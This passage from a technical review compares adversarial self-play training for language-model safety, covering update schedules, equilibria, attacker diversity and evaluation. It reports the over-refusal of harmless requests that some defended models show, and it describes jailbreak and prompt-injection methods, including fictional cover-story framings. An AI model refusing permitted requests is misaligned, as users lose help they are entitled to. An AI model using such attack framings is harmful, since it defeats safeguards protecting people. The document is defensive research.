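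Each run lasted 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs, whichever came first. The reward curves were stable for both models. The table gives the success rate of attacks on the defender for four sets of prepared attacks and for three methods (PAIR, TAP and GCG) that search for attacks on the finished model.

| Test | Original Qwen | After AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% |
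| DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The trained defender still complied with 94.4 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 100 percent. With the same method, Llama 3.1-8B's compliance fell further, from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, while attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent.

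Paulus and colleagues worry that alternation is unstable, but they cite only a general textbook on numerical optimisation in support, and none of their experiments tests the claim. The procedure they criticise trains an attacker, then trains a defender on its attacks, and repeats. Training each side for that long brings it close to a best response to the other, and best responses can overshoot in either order. The worry is therefore little evidence about alternating single gradient steps.

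AdvGame's results include one comparison with an alternating method, Lifelong Safety Alignment by Wang and colleagues, which freezes one model while the other trains, for two rounds. The Lifelong Safety Alignment defender had a lower attack success rate than AdvGame's Llama defender on HarmBench (1.3 against 7.4 percent) and on DAN (0.7 against 42.0 percent). But it complied with only 11 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, against 70 percent for AdvGame. The two methods also used different versions of Llama and different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't show whether alternation caused the excessive refusals.

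### What the AdvGame ablations changed

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it matters. AdvGame's ablations change the attacker, the judge and the model that writes the training text, but never the update order. These are the attack success rates on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
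| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The fixed attacker learns to write in the right format but not to attack better. On HarmBench, a defender trained against it does almost as well as one trained against an improving attacker, so HarmBench is a poor test of update order in this system. WildJailbreak would be a better test, because the attack success rate there nearly doubles when the attacker is fixed.

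The GRPO runs fluctuated much more than the DPO runs, and Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that preference learning suits the game better. But the GRPO runs also used a judge that scored each answer separately. When the DPO version used that kind of judge, its HarmBench result was about the same as GRPO's and its WildJailbreak result was worse. The judge may therefore explain much of the difference in the final scores, though not necessarily the fluctuations.

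### Averaging and relaxation

Removing the averaging did the most damage on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's parameters and uses the averaged models to write all the attacks and answers:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current parameters

The averaging in AdvGame has the same form as relaxation in a linear solver, with γ in place of ω. But relaxation shrinks the steps by moving the parameters themselves only part of the way. In AdvGame, the parameters still take full steps, and the averaging makes each model train against an older version of its opponent.

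That difference matters in the game f = xy. If both parties update simultaneously and respond to the opponent's running average, each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1 + η²(2/γ − 1) when η is much smaller than γ. Without averaging, γ is 1 and the factor is 1 + η². Any γ below 1 makes the run spiral outward faster. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the distance grows by about 0.17 percent per round instead of 0.005 percent.

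Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95. Their formula gives the current parameters 95 percent of the weight, but they also call γ a decay rate, which would normally mean the current parameters get 5 percent. Averaging speeds up the spiral in f = xy under either reading, though only slightly if the current parameters get 95 percent.

So the benefit of averaging in AdvGame probably doesn't come from damping a cycle between attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model training on its own latest text can overfit to recent changes, and that averaging smooths these out. Whether averaging helps also seems to depend on the learning method. With GRPO, averaging raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks against the defender from 14.9 to 33.6 percent, even though that defender also faced a changing attacker. DPO can learn from text written by a different model, while GRPO works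 best on the current model's own text.

Removing the averaging while keeping the attacker fixed would help settle the question. If the defender got just as much worse, the averaging would be stabilising the defender's own learning rather than its interaction with the attacker.

### AdvGRPO: blocks of ten steps

AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, uses GRPO with alternating updates. The attacker first trains alone for 200 steps against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also serves as the judge. It then trains with a Qwen2.5-7B defender for up to 500 steps, and the two take turns being updated, switching every 10 steps.

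The judge scores how fully each answer satisfies a harmful request. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The attacker also receives a reward for coherent prompts that keep to the assigned request and strategy. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it receives a reward for answering these helpfully. The program rescales each reward separately before combining them so that no single reward dominates.

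Early in joint training, the pretrained attacker did well and the defender did poorly. The defender then improved, and both models' rewards rose and fell before levelling off after about 500 steps. Helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high throughout.

| Attack success rate | Base model | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
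| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, but one that complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests (88.8 against 95.6 percent).

Bullwinkel and colleagues also varied the block length, which is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating the effect of the schedule. In the variant they label "w/o Alternating", the models still take turns, but in blocks of one step instead of ten. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate over three runs of 300 steps each.

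| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, N = 10 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Blocks of one step, N = 1 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Rewards not rescaled separately | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Blocks of ten steps did slightly better on all three benchmarks, but with only three runs each, chance could easily produce differences this large. On HarmBench, the gap of 1.1 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.2. These runs also ended at 300 steps, well before the rewards in the main run levelled off, so differences could still appear with longer training.

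Training the attacker first may matter more than block length. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Nearly every attack then fails, which leaves GRPO with little training signal.

All the AdvGRPO variants trained stably, whereas AdvGame's GRPO runs fluctuated widely. Alternation may explain the difference, since every AdvGRPO variant alternated and AdvGame updated both models together. But AdvGRPO also trained small add-on weight matrices instead of the whole network, and used a different judge and different rewards. Separating the effect of alternation from these other differences would require running AdvGRPO with simultaneous updates.

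### Taking turns with old attacks

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses rounds of two attacker updates and one defender update. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model trained with DPO. The attacker's reward depends only on whether its attack succeeds.

The attacker (A) and defender (D) update in turn, but the defender trains on attacks that are already out of date. The numbers below count each model's updates.

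```
A0 attacks D0   ->   attacker learns from the results, giving A1
A1 attacks D0   ->   attacker learns from the results, giving A2
Successful attacks by A0 and A1   ->   defender learns, giving D1
A2 attacks D1   ->   next round
```

The defender trains on A2's attacks only after A2 has faced it. If the attacker updated only once per round, both models would learn from the same conversations, and the schedule would be simultaneous.

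In the main run, the defender never caught up with the attacker. Over the last four of 24 attacker updates, training attacks succeeded against the current defender 57 to 65 percent of the time. The attacker took up to 128 optimiser steps per round and the defender about 12, so the defender's limited training is a more likely explanation than the order of updates.

Tava compared this run with one in which the defender stayed frozen. When both final attackers faced the original defender, the one trained against a changing defender succeeded in 84 percent of attempts and the other in 67 percent. Training against a changing defender may therefore have made the attacker more effective, even against the defender it started with, but there was only one run of each kind.

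The attacker sometimes changed abruptly. Tava measured how far it had moved from its base model. This measure was usually below 3, but it briefly reached 979 in the main run and 2,562 in the run with the frozen defender. A frozen defender can't take part in a cycle, so the larger jump must have come from the attacker's own training. Halving the attacker's learning rate kept the measure below 5 through the first 20 updates.

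The first two attacker updates also show how noisy these comparisons are. Until then the two runs had the same settings, the same random seed and an untrained defender, yet the measure after the first update was about 2 in one run and 192 in the other. A difference between two single runs with different schedules could easily be noise of this kind. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, an earlier study, used the same schedule, and all three of its runs completed training without meeting any of its criteria for a failed run.

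### GPT-Red: simultaneous training at scale

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example of simultaneous training. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that another model will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

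For each task, the attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and can revise it repeatedly, up to a limit. The program discards the test conversations and runs the final attack. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both then learn from the results.

To study the dynamics, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one attacker and a model from the GPT-5 series as defender. The attack success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist the attacker's current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

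Cycling could produce the same curve, so Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different points in the run. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily. Together, these results are good evidence of lasting progress, at least on the instruction-following tasks in the experiment.

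Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against two kinds of frozen attacker, one that could test its attacks first and one that couldn't. The defender that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. In a separate experiment, attackers trained against a frozen defender did well against that defender but worse against others. These comparisons support training both models, but a fair test of simultaneous updates would need to compare them with alternating updates in which both models learn.

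The final GPT-Red run used many defenders, drawn from OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues report that training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of strategies.

### Alternation between model generations

OpenAI's production models train against GPT-Red on a much slower, alternating schedule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks only after GPT-Red had finished training. Earlier production models had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.3 according to the post or GPT-5.2 according to the paper. Each round takes a full model generation, in which an attacker trains against existing models and the next production model then trains on its attacks.

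OpenAI's models have become more robust from one generation to the next. One class of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for prompt injections that come directly from a user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections.

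The last figure was measured at the point in the cycle that most favours the defender, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks but GPT-Red had not yet trained against GPT-5.6. In the Go experiments, defenders also looked strong until the next attacker had trained for long enough. A better test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the robustness would generalise to attacks and tasks held out of training. They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89 percent in the best case.

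### The cost of fresh conversations

With simultaneous updates, one batch of conversations can train both models, whereas strict alternation requires new text after each update. This is slow for language models because generating and judging text can take a large share of the training time.

AdvGame's extra computation comes from the number of texts its models write per request. Under simultaneous updates, the attacker writes two attacks and the defender writes two answers to each. Under alternating updates, the attacker's update needs only one answer per attack, because the updated defender makes the preview in step 5 unnecessary.

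| Schedule | Attacks | Answers | Texts per request | Texts in 1,000 rounds of 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | 4 | 6 | 192,000 |
| Alternating, new answers only | 2 | 6 | 8 | 256,000 |
| Alternating, all new text | 4 | 6 | 10 | 320,000 |

Alternating updates take less compute when the defender is updated first, because the attacker hasn't changed and its attacks can be reused. Only the new defender's responses have to be generated. This saving applies to single-turn attacks. In a longer conversation, the attacker's later messages depend on the defender's replies, so the whole conversation has to be run again.

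Alternation also adds waiting time. Suppose the two models run on separate hardware, a batch takes R hours to generate, and each model takes U hours to update. A simultaneous round takes R + U hours. An alternating round that generates an entirely new batch before the second update takes up to 2R + 2U hours, twice as long.

Longer blocks reduce the number of swaps but not the amount of text, because the model that is learning still needs a new batch at every step. In AdvGRPO, a 300-step run has about 150 steps for each model and needs 300 batches. Simultaneous updates could provide the same number of steps with the equivalent of about 225 batches. The reduction is a quarter instead of a half because half of the defender's requests are harmless ones that don't involve the attacker.

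Tava's schedule requires less generated text because the defender learns from up to 64 of the attacker's existing successful attacks. Collecting 64 new successes would take about 1,500 attacks at the 4 percent success rate typical of early training in the earlier study, and about 160 at the later rate of 40 percent. Since each round already includes 3,072 attacks, collecting new successes would increase sampling by about 50 percent at the start of training and 5 percent at the end.

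GPT-Red would need the most extra compute under strict alternation. Its attacker tests drafts on the defender before submitting an attack, so the attacker would have to repeat the whole search after every defender update. If it tests 10 drafts per attack, the defender runs 11 times for each conversation it can learn from.

Sampling new text after each update may help little when the learning rate is small, because the model writes almost the same text as before and the two schedules train on nearly the same data. In strongly coupled games, alternation can bring a κ-fold speed-up, which would easily make up for doubling the sampling compute. But none of these studies tuned the learning rate separately for each schedule, so there is no evidence yet that language models gain this advantage.

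### Schedules and results side by side

The table sets each system's schedule beside its results.

| System | Schedule | Training behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame with DPO | Simultaneous | Stable | HarmBench 31.6% → 4.7% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Simultaneous | Large fluctuations | HarmBench 31.6% → 14.9% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Alternating, blocks of 10 | Stable | HarmBench 18.8% → 8.1% |
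| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Alternating, blocks of 10 | Rewards level off at about 500 steps | HarmBench 18.8% → 4.7% |
| AdvGRPO ablation | Alternating, blocks of 1 | Stable | HarmBench 18.8% → 6.0% |
| Tava | Two attacker updates, then one defender update on older attacks | Brief jumps in the attacker | Attacker ahead at the end |
| GPT-Red | Simultaneous | Repeated dips and recoveries | Later attackers stronger |
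| OpenAI's production models | Alternating by generation | Robustness rises with each release | 0.05% failures on GPT-Red's direct injections |

AdvGame and AdvGRPO both reach a 4.7 percent attack success rate on HarmBench, but this doesn't make the two schedules equally good. Both teams started from the same Qwen model, yet one measured its attack success rate as 31.6 percent and the other as 18.8 percent. AdvGame used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were harmful, while AdvGRPO used each benchmark's recommended classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's scores into their comparison without retesting its defender. AdvGRPO also needed an attacker twice as large to reach 4.7 percent.

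*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender, and compares this with training it in only one role. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains three roles and tests its attacker with and without the iterative loop. Neither comparison isolates the effect of simultaneous versus alternating updates.

AdvGame would be a convenient place to compare simultaneous and alternating updates, because the defender could update first and then answer the same attacks again before the attacker updates. The two versions would need the same models, judge and number of updates, with a learning rate tuned for each. If results vary as much between runs as they did in AdvGRPO, it would take about 30 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 1.1 points on HarmBench.

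## What language-model training settles into

Several of these training runs ended with flat reward curves. A flat curve may mean that neither model can improve further. It can also appear when the two models' updates cancel out, or when the attacker keeps repeating attacks that the defender already resists.

### A guarantee that holds at equilibrium

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. It receives different instructions for each role and reasons privately before each turn. Every training step updates the shared weights using the results of both roles, so there is no update order to choose.

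The method comes with a safety theorem about a simplified zero-sum game, which makes three assumptions about the defender's reward:

- An unsafe answer earns −1.
- A safe answer earns at least 0.
- A refusal is always safe and earns 0.

The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
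2. The attacker could send only that prompt, which would give the defender −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is also −1.
3. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by changing alone, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and for a defender that samples, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a defender answers a request safely 90 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and harmfully 10 percent of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.35. An attacker that can keep the defender's average reward at 0 with other prompts gains nothing by sending this one, so the harmful answers can persist at equilibrium.

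The theorem also doesn't prove that training reaches an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges, and the results suggest that training didn't reach one. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
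| Attack success, DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 54.0 → 23.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 |

These are large improvements, but between a fifth and a half of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked after training, even though the defender's rate of harmless answers had levelled off near 100 percent during training. No attacks would work at the equilibrium in the theorem. Differences between judges are unlikely to explain so many successful attacks.

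Defenders trained only on fixed attacks reached near-perfect harmlessness in training even sooner, but they generalised less well. WildJailbreak attacks on the 14B model succeeded 50.5 percent of the time after fixed-attack training, compared with 37.2 percent after self-play.

### Can refusing everything be an equilibrium?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that the theorem's game has a useless equilibrium, in which the attacker sends only malicious prompts and the defender refuses everything. No safe answer to these prompts earns more than 0, so the defender can't do better by changing its strategy alone. The attacker can't either, because no prompt can make a defender that refuses everything earn less than 0.

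An ideal defender, which handles malicious prompts safely and answers all others as helpfully as possible, is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn exactly 0, so they are indistinguishable by reward.

This criticism is correct for the theorem's game, but Self-RedTeam's training rewards rule out the useless equilibrium. The defender gains or loses h depending on whether its answer is harmless, and separately gains or loses r depending on whether it was right to refuse.

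| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |

A perfect defender earns h + r on every prompt, the most possible. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same reward, so a defender at any equilibrium must earn h + r whatever the attacker sends. It must therefore refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one. (This leaves out separate rewards for formatting and for keeping the request's original intent.)

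Training can still drift towards refusal. In a version without private reasoning, Llama answered only 52.8 percent of the harmless requests. With the full method, which also trains on examples of ordinary helpful answers, it answered 93.6 percent.

### Two roles in one set of weights

La Malfa and colleagues also object that sharing weights weakens the contest between attacker and defender. The game f = xy shows how this could happen. If x and y are the same number θ, the defender's step subtracts ηθ and the attacker's step adds ηθ, so the steps cancel and θ never changes. At θ = 1, the loss stays constant, even though a defender with its own parameter could lower it immediately.

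If the players also have their own curvatures, a and c, each step multiplies θ by 1 − η(a + c), which does not depend on the coupling between the players. In this small game, sharing a parameter prevents cycling only because it removes the interaction that causes cycling.

La Malfa and colleagues call the corresponding outcome in language models "self-consistency". The same model is trained as both attacker and defender, so both updates change the same weights. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's update makes the model more likely to produce that attack, while the defender's update corrects the model's answer to it. When an attack fails, the model becomes less likely to produce it. A separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail, so only interference between the two updates can be an effect of sharing weights.

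The analysis leaves out the role instructions, which allow one network to behave differently as attacker and defender. A large enough model may be able to learn both behaviours, so experiments are needed to determine whether the updates interfere badly.

The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a small set of add-on weights for each role. The table compares attack success rates, in percent.

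| Model and test | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate add-on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 3B, DAN | 67.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| 3B, HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 7B, DAN | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| 14B, DAN | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

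Separate weights clearly helped the smallest model, but results for the larger two are mixed. Larger models may have more room for both roles, which would explain this pattern. But Self-RedTeam also changes all the weights, which seems to have damaged the 3B model more generally. With Self-RedTeam, the 3B model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5 to 67.1 percent, while the add-on version scored 73.8 percent.

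The evidence about the attackers is stronger. On 100 harmful requests to the original models, the separately trained attackers succeeded 35 times at 3B and 24 times at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18 times at 3B and 9 times at 7B. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, the separately trained attackers won 17 percent of the time at 3B and 18 percent at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's won 6 percent at both sizes.

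Part of the 3B gap arose simply because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of an actual prompt. The two methods also differ in how many weights they train, so a run in which both roles share one set of add-on weights would test sharing more cleanly. Separate weights don't guarantee stability, since some runs with add-on weights collapsed into strings of exclamation marks.

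### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

AdvGame trains two separate models, and Paulus and colleagues argue that its game has exactly one equilibrium. Each model maximises its expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The proof treats each model as a table with a separate, freely chosen set of probabilities for every input. For a prompt x, the defender's best probability for an answer y is then

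π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model and R is the defender's reward. The attacker doesn't appear in this formula. It can make a prompt more or less common, but it can't change the best answer to that prompt. The attacker's best response does depend on the defender, so the dependence runs in one direction only.

In the language of linear solvers, the system is block triangular:

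```
                        depends on
                   defender    attacker
Defender's optimum [   D           0   ]
Attacker's optimum [   C           A   ]
```

With exact best responses, training therefore converges in at most two sweeps. When updates are simultaneous, the defender reaches its optimum in the first sweep and the attacker responds to it in the second. Alternating updates take one sweep if the defender goes first and two if the attacker does.

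For gradient steps near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues come only from the diagonal blocks D and A, whichever order the models update in. The coupling C can't cause cycling or divergence, however strong it is. If real training had this structure, the choice between simultaneous and alternating updates would hardly matter.

It doesn't, for two reasons. AdvGame's reward depends on the original request as well as the rewritten prompt, so the table needs a separate row for each combination. The actual defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest, as Paulus and colleagues note in an appendix. (In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the judge labels the rewritten prompt itself.)

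Suppose the attacker can turn both a burglar's request and a locked-out homeowner's request into the same question about picking a lock. The matrix then no longer contains the zero, and the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker uses the question for each. The attacker gains by using it for homeowners if the defender usually refuses, and for burglars if the defender usually answers.

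Coupling also returns because one network has to answer every prompt with the same weights. Take a defender with a single number x and two prompts, one with loss (x − 1)² and the other with loss (x + 1)². If the attacker sends the first prompt with probability w, the expected loss is

w(x − 1)² + (1 − w)(x + 1)² = x² + 2xy + 1, where y = 1 − 2w

The defender's best response to the attacker's mix y is x = −y. The attacker's best response is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. If the two alternate best responses, the defender switches between x = 1 and x = −1 forever once the attacker has moved.

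A penalty of (c/2)y² for moving away from an even mix gives the attacker's objective some curvature in y. The convergence condition b² < ac applies again, with a = 2 and b = 2, so best responses converge from every start only if c is above 2. A large network may be able to treat many prompts almost separately, which would make the coupling weak. But the uniqueness proof doesn't establish this or rule out cycles in AdvGame's actual training.

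### When the attacker repeats itself

An attacker can also stop improving because it has narrowed to a few kinds of attack. Once the defender resists those, nearly every attempt fails, and GRPO gives the attacker little training signal. Both models' reward curves can then flatten even though many other attacks would still work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues selected AdvGRPO's final defender when the attack reward began to level off. They reasoned that further training would only risk fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow set of strategies. They also suggested that this narrowness explains the defender's relatively weak results on DAN, whose attacks differ from those in its training.

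In one experiment, three attackers each trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 and then generated eight attacks per request. The first had no measure to preserve randomness. The second received a bonus for keeping its first five tokens unpredictable, since the opening usually sets the strategy. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which rebalances each update to keep the overall randomness of the text steady.

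| Measure | No remedy | Bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without a remedy, the attacker nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. OPEFO did not change this strategy. With the bonus, the attacker also used cover stories involving documentaries, training courses and security consultants, but these were of the same general kind. The bonus was also hard to tune, and raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent.

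Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward is the cause. GRPO reinforces whatever framing works reliably and doesn't reward the attacker for trying others. They propose rewarding attacks that use a new strategy, which neither remedy did.

Training against a changing defender can make an attacker's tactics more varied. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, GPT-4o sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 percent, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

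Training against a single changing defender isn't always enough, as GPT-Red's early runs showed. Wallace and colleagues found that a varied group of defenders worked better. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then took the attacks that succeeded against one model and tried them on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The attacks therefore varied across defenders, but those on any single defender could still be alike.

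### Adding a judge that learns

*TriPlay-RL* trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. It updates one model per phase, in the order attacker, defender, judge, then repeats the cycle. The solver examples show that the order of updates can decide whether a run with this kind of three-party alternating schedule converges.

The judge may add less coupling than a third adversary would. It learns to match the majority vote of several outside models, so the correct verdict on a given answer doesn't depend on the current attacker or defender. If the judge could learn each verdict separately, its optimum would be fixed, as the defender's is in AdvGame's proof. The attacker and defender would still depend on the judge and on each other.

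The rewards discourage repetitive attacks and blanket refusals. The attacker loses reward when a successful attack resembles earlier ones in wording or meaning, and it must also succeed against several families of models. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, helpful guidance. If every prompt has some safe and helpful answer, refusing everything is never a best response.

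After 16 rounds, the 14B attacker's success rate had risen from 21.8 to 67.8 percent against Qwen3-8B and from 60 to 90 percent against a Llama-based model. After 10 rounds, the success rate of JailBreakBench attacks on the 14B defender had fallen from 31.5 to 4.6 percent. These tests are better evidence of progress than the training rewards because they used fixed opponents and prompts, but they don't show whether a different update order would have done as well.

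### How to check a run that has stopped moving

The most direct check is to freeze the defender and train new attackers against it. Their success estimates how much an attacker could still gain, which would be zero at an equilibrium. The estimate can be too low because new attackers can also get stuck, as some did in the Go experiments, so it helps to train several from different starting points.

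Testing with existing attack methods is a substitute that takes fewer resources, but the methods need to differ from the attacks used in training. On the 14B model, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of PAIR, which refines a single prompt, from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76 to 66 percent.

Testing the final defender against saved attackers, as in the Go experiments, can reveal cycling. But a defender trained against a collapsed attacker can easily pass this test, because all the saved attackers may use the same few strategies.

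Developers therefore also need to measure the variety of attack strategies. In AdvGRPO, the bonus made the wording more varied, but most of the attacks were still cover stories. The measurement should include only coherent attacks that keep the original request's intent, since random text would score well on most measures of variety.

Finally, the defender should answer harmless requests, including ones that look like attacks. Latent adversarial training is a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. In Self-RedTeam's comparison, it almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1-8B, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

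These measurements depend heavily on the set-up, and also on the choice of requests. When Paulus and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model trained with the same defence, it answered 62 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. AdvGame raised Llama's compliance from 84.4 to 88.0 percent on XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words, but sharply lowered it on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests are structured like jailbreaks.
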